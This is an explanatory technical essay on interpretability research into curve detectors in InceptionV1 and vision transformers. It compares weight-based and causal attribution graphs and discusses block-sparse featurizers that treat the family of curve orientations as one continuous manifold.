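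Almost all the evidence for the universality claim of 2020 came from convolutional networks. Vision transformers use attention instead of convolution, and the three models were trained in different ways. If curve detectors still form from line detectors, the cause is more likely to be something in natural images, or in what a network needs to recognise them, than the convolutional design.

This supports universality in which features the networks use, but doesn't show that they combine those features in the same way. In InceptionV1, the main evidence for the algorithm was the arrangement of the weights, in which each line or early curve excites the curve detector from the positions where it runs along the curve's tangent. The residual replacement model averages over patches, so its edges have no positions. Its graph would show lines leading to curves whether the curve feature responds only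 when the lines form an arc or whenever several lines at the right angles are present. Researchers could distinguish these cases by keeping the patches separate and testing whether a line detector excites L3#801 only from positions where the line would run along the curve's tangent.

The ViT's curves may also differ in kind from InceptionV1's. Together, the ViT's curve features cover all angles, but the researchers tested them with drawings that had a whole curve inside each patch. A curve with a radius of 60 pixels, which InceptionV1's detectors prefer, turns only about 15 degrees across a 16-pixel patch. The ViT's features may therefore be more like the tiny curves of conv2d2 than the ten detectors in mixed3b. Attention could let L3#801 combine neighbouring patches into a larger curve, but showing this would again require a graph with positions.

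Tracing one curve feature doesn't show that the others form the same way. For InceptionV1, the strongest reason to generalise was that the weights of one detector, when rotated, matched those of another. The equivalent test here would be to trace the circuits for curve features at several angles and check whether their line inputs rotate by the same amount as the curves. The causality scores don't test this circuit either, because they are averages over circuits for class labels. Deleting L1#299 and measuring the drop in L3#801's activation on drawn curves would be a more direct check.

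Vision transformers also have features with no obvious counterpart among InceptionV1's curves. Position detectors, for example, respond to a particular row, column or patch regardless of what the image contains. One circuit combines several of these detectors into a feature for the left side of an object. The circuit also includes an error node, which represents the part of the stream that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the explanation includes an unknown contribution.

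### What each kind of edge can show

A weight between two features applies to any input, including ones nobody has tried, and a grid of weights shows where the earlier feature has to appear. But the connection may have no influence in practice, because the two features never occur together or because later layers don't use the result.

A causal effect leaves such connections out. It also handles ReLUs better when an image determines which paths are open. For example, multiplied weights cancel for the boundary detector 3b:345, but in any one photograph, one of the two sets of high-low frequency detectors that feed it is usually inactive, so its derivative is zero and it can't cancel the other.

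But the same property hides inhibition. Suppose a curve detector has a strong negative weight from an early curve feature with the opposite orientation. In a photograph of the preferred curve, the opposing feature is at or near its usual value, so $u-u'$ is about 0. In a photograph of the opposing curve, the detector is off, so $\nabla_u d$ is 0. The estimated effect is close to zero in both cases, although this connection is partly why InceptionV1's detectors don't respond to opposing curves. Hamblin and colleagues could find the connections that inhibit conv4:53 because they worked with negative responses, before a ReLU removed them. A graph built only from active features would need a similar change.

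Unlike weights, effects also depend on the choice of images, the quantity $m$ and the baseline $u'$. If $m$ is the score for "freight car", graffiti has a large effect. If $m$ is the activation of a curve detector, the same image gives a different graph. Both graphs can be correct, but neither is the single, fixed circuit that researchers in 2020 hoped to read from the network.

### Feature graphs for language models

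Marks and colleagues developed their version for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. With SAE features as nodes, fewer than 100 explained most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. They studied a circuit of 86 nodes in detail for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some detect where the clause about it begins, and others promote the matching verb form. They had raised the threshold for including nodes to keep the circuit small enough to label. Its faithfulness was only 0.21, so much of the behaviour lies outside the part they could describe.

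Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combine effects and weights. They replace a model's MLPs with a relative of the SAE whose features can write to all later layers. For one prompt, they then hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct paths to the later one. As with attributions across one layer of InceptionV1, the incoming edges add up to the later feature's total before its activation function. Ameisen and colleagues call the result an attribution graph.

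They found the weights alone often harder to interpret than these graphs, because many weights were interference. Multiplying each weight by the feature's activation removes every edge from a feature that is inactive on the prompt. However, each prompt needs its own graph, which can have millions of edges and, after pruning, often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows what information moved between words but not why it moved.

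The largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back so that the outputs match exactly, but the two models may still reach that output in different ways. To check this, they changed features and compared the results with the graph. The two were generally consistent, with some deviations. According to Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, researchers at several other organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method.

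Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) weakened the case for replacing neurons with SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that earlier comparisons had often used the outputs of an MLP as "neurons". Those outputs are mixtures of the actual neurons, and no activation function acts on them individually. On the same kind of agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. With a better method of estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly as few nodes as with SAE features.

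This doesn't make each neuron easy to interpret, but it removes one reason to think SAE features must be the right nodes. If the neurons in the ViT comparison were coordinates of the residual stream, they too were mixtures, and we may not be able to infer much about the neurons inside the MLPs from the gap between 61.4% and 94.1%.

Gao and colleagues criticise feature graphs for a different reason. They argue that a graph that hides complicated calculations behind its nodes and edges may partly reflect the researchers' choice of nodes. Their sparse transformers use the weights themselves as edges. At the same overall performance, these models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary transformers. In causal tests, keeping only the circuit preserved performance on its task, and deleting only the circuit severely damaged it.

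Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models. To study existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The method worked less well in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

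A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models each have a meaning of their own, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models used for comparison.

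## The curve family as one continuous feature (2026)

Researchers gave each curve detector its own node, whether they used weights or causal effects as edges. But a curve can have any orientation, and no ten orientations are special. When a curve rotates by a few degrees, the activations of several neighbouring detectors change slightly. The ten neurons might therefore be samples of a single continuous quantity rather than ten separate features.

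The SAE results also suggest that the curve family is one continuous feature. Gorton found curve features at orientations where no neuron responds well, and might have found more in between with a larger SAE. If the number of curve features depends on the size of the SAE, that number can't be a property of InceptionV1.

In June 2026, a team at Goodfire, an interpretability company, developed this idea in *Structuring Sparsity*. The team included Nick Cammarata, who had led the 2020 experiments on the curve detectors. *Structuring Sparsity* describes the curve family as a feature manifold, a curved region of activation space in which each point represents one orientation. Goodfire lists similar shapes already found elsewhere, including loops for the days of the week and the months of the year, and smooth surfaces for colors in image models.

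### Group crosscoders

Gorton had taken a step in this direction in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024). A crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, rebuilds several sets of activations from one list of features. Researchers first used crosscoders to match features across layers or models, and Gorton used one to match features across rotated and mirrored copies of the same photograph.

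Each photograph has 32 versions, made up of 16 rotations spaced 22.5 degrees apart and their mirror images. The encoder receives the mixed3b activations at one position in the original, and the decoder predicts the activations at the matching position in all 32 versions. The layer has 480 neurons, so each feature has a decoder vector $d_i$ of 15,360 numbers, divided into 32 segments, one for each version.

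Rearranging the segments simulates a rotation or reflection $g$ of the feature. To compare two features, Gorton took the highest cosine similarity that any such rearrangement produced:

$$S_{ij} = \max_g\, \cos(d_i,\; g\cdot d_j)$$

By this measure, a feature for curves that bulge upward and one for curves that bulge to the right are nearly identical, because rotating one by 90 degrees gives the other. On a two-dimensional plot of these similarities, the features formed clear clusters that mostly matched the families people had found by hand. The features of an ordinary SAE were less clearly separated by family. The decoder vectors also showed each feature's symmetry. A curve feature's segments matched again only after a full turn, while a line feature's matched after 180 degrees.

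This automates much of the search for families, but Gorton had to choose the transformations in advance, and she showed the symmetries of only three features. The crosscoder still has a separate feature for each orientation. Goodfire reports that a group of SAE features can reconstruct a manifold that none of them covers alone, but someone first has to work out which features belong together. A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) learns the groups during training.

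### A sum of points on manifolds

*Structuring Sparsity* starts from an assumption about how a network builds its activations. Let $\mathcal{M}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{M}_M$ be manifolds in activation space, one for each feature. An activation vector $x$ is then

$$x = \sum_{i\in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

where $S$ is the small set of features present. Each of these features contributes one point from its manifold. For curve orientation, the simplest manifold is a circle. One number, the angle, picks out a point on it, but the circle lies in a plane, so describing it takes two directions. In an ordinary SAE, a feature can contribute only $f_i d_i$, a longer or shorter copy of a single direction.

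A BSF gives each feature a block of $b$ directions, the rows of a matrix $D_g$. In the version that the team calls Grassmannian, these directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The encoder and decoder are

$$z_g = \gamma\, x D_g^{T}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{g\in K} z_g D_g$$

where $z_g$ lists the block's $b$ coordinates and $\gamma$ is one learned number shared by all blocks. The set $K$ contains the $k$ blocks with the largest norms, calculated as

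$$\lVert z_g\rVert = \sqrt{z_{g1}^2 + \cdots + z_{gb}^2}$$

The norm measures how strongly the feature is present, and the coordinates give the position on its manifold. Training minimises the reconstruction error. A second version learns a separate encoder, and a third shrinks all the norms and drops the blocks that reach zero.

The difference from an SAE shows up in a small invented case with three blocks of two directions each:

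| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.9, 0) | (−0.1, 0.2) |
| Norm | 1 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

A BSF with $k = 1$ keeps block 1 whole. If the block's coordinates, 0.6 and 0.8, stand for the cosine and sine of a curve's orientation, the orientation is 53 degrees. A top-k SAE with the same six directions and $k = 2$ keeps the two largest numbers, 0.9 and 0.8. Losing the 0.6 changes the orientation to 90 degrees, and the 0.9 is part of a second feature.

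BSFs also don't apply a ReLU to the coordinates. Cosine and sine are both positive for only a quarter of the circle, so a ReLU would set at least one of them to zero on the other three quarters.

### Why an SAE cuts a circle into pieces

Suppose a feature's contributions form a circle of radius 1. Two perpendicular directions with signed coordinates describe every point exactly, but most points require both. An SAE with ten directions evenly spaced around the circle can approximate each point with only one. No point is more than 18 degrees from the nearest direction, so the squared error is at most $\sin^2 18° \approx 0.095$. With twenty directions, it is at most about 0.024. An SAE that must keep few features active therefore does better with many similar directions than with two that are often active together.

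The same thing happens in models that control robots. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies BSFs to these models and shows many SAE features covering a single helix. It also explains that a block has to activate as a whole because, if its coordinates could be active independently, it would split into ordinary one-dimensional features.

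*Structuring Sparsity* extends this explanation to the curve neurons, but they need a different one. InceptionV1 was trained to predict correct labels, not to produce a sparse reconstruction, and it still learned separate neurons for separate orientations. The tiling by neurons is therefore a property of the network, even if the tiling by SAE features is an artefact of the method.

### A test with known manifolds

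The team first tried BSFs on artificial data. They placed 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half were straight lines, and the rest had shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each of the 300,000 training examples was the sum of four points, one from each of four randomly chosen features. For each feature, the team found the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence, and measured how well that block alone rebuilt the feature's contribution:

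$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert m^{(j)} - \hat{m}^{(j)}\rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert m^{(j)} - \bar{m}\rVert^2}$$

Here $m^{(j)}$ is the true contribution in example $j$, $\hat{m}^{(j)}$ is the block's version, and $\bar{m}$ is the average contribution. The three kinds of BSF scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99. A top-k SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many of its best-fitting directions as each feature's shape required.

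Two other methods with multidimensional features, SMixAE and MFA, scored about 0.71 and 0.38. Their scores rose to about 0.85 and 0.88 when the team changed them to select a few blocks and add them up. This suggests that selecting and adding whole blocks matters more than the other details of the design. But the team generated the test data to match the BSF's assumptions, with no noise and no tendency for certain features to occur together. The test shows that BSFs work when those assumptions hold, which they may not in InceptionV1.

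### One block for every orientation

For InceptionV1, the team trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16 directions per block, far more than a circle needs. *Structuring Sparsity* doesn't name the layer or the training images, though the comparison with the ten curve detectors suggests the layer was mixed3b. When the team tested drawn curves at 1,800 orientations, 0.2 degrees apart, a single block stayed active at every orientation. On a radial tuning curve, the neurons and SAE features appear as separate petals, while the block covers the whole circle as one connected region.

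Staying active is a fairly weak requirement on drawings like these, because a BSF always keeps $k$ blocks, however small their norms, and a plain drawing contains little that would activate the other blocks. Rotated photographs would be a harder test, because their textures and objects could activate other blocks strongly enough to take the $k$ places.

### Fourier modes of orientation

As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ traces a closed loop in activation space. A Fourier decomposition writes this loop as a sum of simpler ones, called modes or harmonics:

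$$m(\theta) = \bar{m} + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big(\cos(\omega\theta)\,p_\omega + \sin(\omega\theta)\,q_\omega\big)$$

The vectors $p_\omega$ and $q_\omega$ set the plane and size of each loop. Mode $\omega$ goes round its loop $\omega$ times while the curve turns once. These are the pairs $(\cos\omega\theta, \sin\omega\theta)$ for four orientations:

| Orientation $\theta$ | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
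|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | (1, 0) |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Mode 1 has a different value for every orientation. Mode 2 has the same value for a curve and for one that bulges the opposite way, and mode 3 repeats every 120 degrees.

In the curve block, the first three modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. A mode's variance grows with the square of its loop's size. If the block had only two modes, with circular loops of radius 2 and 1, their shares would be 80% and 20%.

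The higher modes allow narrower detectors. A neuron that reads only the first coordinate of mode 1 receives $\cos\theta$, which is positive up to 90 degrees on either side of its preferred orientation. If it adds the first coordinates of all three modes, the total is 3 at 0 degrees, falls to 0 at 45 degrees, and never rises more than slightly above 0 beyond that. Ten neurons with rotated versions of these weights would look like ten separate curve detectors, although they all read from the same block.

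### What the harmonics can't decide

Any closed loop has a Fourier decomposition, even one made of noise, so the team checked whether noise could explain the higher modes. They kept mode 1 of the block's input and replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength. Modes 2 and 3 then each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance. The higher modes in the real block must therefore come from the network's response to curves.

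But separate detectors would produce harmonics too. Suppose each neuron's activation follows a bell curve around its preferred orientation, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, or $\sigma \approx 0.35$ in radians. The variance of mode $\omega$ is then proportional to $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2}$, no matter how many neurons there are or how they are spaced. The last row of the table shows this invented family next to the team's measurements:

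| Share of variance | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's raw curve response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Bell-shaped detectors, $\sigma$ = 20° | 43.4% | 30.1% | 16.4% | 7.0% |

The invented detectors come close to the network's raw response. This match shows that the harmonics are compatible with both a ring of overlapping detectors and a continuous loop, which can be the same set of points in activation space. It doesn't prove that the real neurons work like the invented ones, because the width of 20 degrees is a choice that happens to fit.

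In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun present the harmonics as symmetries the network has learned, and argue that the second harmonic explains why certain curve-detecting neurons repeat every 180 degrees. This would fit the early curve detectors' echoes, which are weak responses to the opposite orientation. However, in their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues include edge and line detectors among their examples of 180-degree symmetry, and show the curve detectors as a family that needs the full 360 degrees.

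Mode 2 could also come from a line feature that shares the block and responds to the nearly straight parts of a curve. Testing the block on drawings of straight lines would help show whether it holds one feature or two.

### Replies since June 2026

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, August 2026) repeated the synthetic test with blocks of three directions. The BSF scored 0.77 and an SAE scored 0.36. Grouping the SAE's features after training raised its score to between 0.60 and 0.65, so a BSF wasn't needed for much of the improvement over the original SAE. But when certain features tended to occur together, the grouped SAEs fell to between 0.41 and 0.59, while the BSF stayed at 0.77.

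They also found that BSFs sometimes split a manifold between blocks. Over ten training runs, the same shape ended up in one block in some runs and in two in others. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent this, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. A new selection rule, which makes overlapping blocks compete for a feature, raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. In the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were still split among several blocks. The opposite error also occurred, with up to three one-dimensional features sharing a block.

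A single block therefore doesn't always correspond to a single feature. The InceptionV1 result would be more convincing if all the curves fell in a single block in each of several training runs.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend one-dimensional features. They assume that a language model's representation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and that no small set of these directions comes close to cancelling out. They prove that if the features also occur in enough different combinations, the list is essentially unique, and any shorter list that describes the representation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They also prove that larger SAEs should recover more of the same list, beginning with the most common features.

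In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features. This is evidence against the view that SAE features in general depend on SAE size. But the curve family is a difficult case for the theory, because ten directions in one plane violate its main assumption, since any three of them are linearly dependent.

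If InceptionV1's curve features are atoms, their preferred orientations should stay the same as the SAE grows. If they are samples of a continuum, a larger SAE should divide the circle of orientations again at new angles. Checking for similar directions wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two, because if the larger SAE has a curve feature every 10 degrees, each old feature is within 5 degrees of a new one and would count as matched either way. Testing the features on drawn curves could show whether the preferred orientations had moved.

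### A subspace as a node

If the whole curve family becomes one node, a single weight can't describe its connections. *Structuring Sparsity* doesn't define an edge between two blocks, but the 2020 formula $n_1 W n_2^T$ has a natural extension. Replacing each direction with a block gives a matrix:

$$E = D_1 W D_2^{T}$$

For blocks of $b_1$ and $b_2$ directions, $E$ is a $b_1 \times b_2$ matrix. In the closest published work, a brief experiment, Jerpelea and Ananthram trained linear maps between layers and used BSFs to examine what the maps preserved.

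Suppose an early and a full curve block each have the coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Two possible edges are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2\\ -2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first doubles the coordinates and keeps the orientation. The second also doubles them, but turns every orientation by 90 degrees.

The symmetry of the curve circuit makes such matrices simple. If we consider four early detectors 90 degrees apart and ignore positions in the kernel, a full detector has a weight of +1 from the early detector with the same orientation, −1 from the opposite one, and 0 from the other two. If the early detectors carry mode 1, the full detector receives $\cos\theta - (-\cos\theta) = 2\cos\theta$. If they carry mode 2, it receives $\cos 2\theta - \cos 2\theta = 0$. The sixteen weights of the family therefore double mode 1 and cancel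 mode 2. Echoes also cancel, because they repeat after 180 degrees.

In a 2020 footnote, Olah and colleagues pointed to the general rule that a Fourier transform can turn the symmetric weights between two families into a separate multiplication for each mode.

Larger nodes don't always make a smaller graph. A convolutional edge needs one matrix for each of the 25 positions in a 5×5 kernel, or 6,400 numbers for two blocks of 16 directions, while the grids between ten early and ten full detectors have only 2,500. Keeping only the first three modes, which take up six directions, would reduce the matrices to 900 numbers.

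### The case for keeping the neurons

The matrix describes only the connection before the ReLU. In a BSF, all sets of perpendicular axes within a block are equivalent, since rotating them changes neither the norm nor the reconstruction. A ReLU, however, acts along the neurons' axes. It changes the point (−0.7, 0.7) to (0, 0.7), but if the axes were turned 45 degrees counterclockwise, the point would lie on the positive side of one of them and the ReLU would not change it.

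In the example with four detectors, each full detector received $2\cos\theta$, which is pure mode 1. After the ReLU, about 84% of the variance is in mode 1 and 15% is in mode 2, so the ReLU has recreated the mode that the weights cancelled. Working this out requires knowing which directions correspond to neurons, as well as the block and its matrix.

The hand-written network and the weights between neurons also provide evidence for the neurons, but not for the block. *Structuring Sparsity* reports no intervention on the curve block, so it doesn't show that later layers use orientation as a single continuous quantity. The team did intervene in SDXL, an image generator, where moving to different points within one block produced pretzels of different shapes.

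Blocks may be more useful in models whose neurons are harder to interpret than InceptionV1's curve detectors. In the last layer of DINOv3, blocks with room for 16 dimensions used about three on average. Blocks of two to four directions also described the activations more compactly than one-dimensional features did at the same error.

Researchers could compare the two descriptions by replacing the block's contribution with $m(\theta)$ for orientations in a gap between neurons and recording the circle detectors in mixed4a. If those detectors respond as strongly as they do on either side of the gap, later layers can use the continuous representation even where no curve neuron is well tuned. If their response drops, the spacing of the ten neurons still limits what the network can do with a curve.
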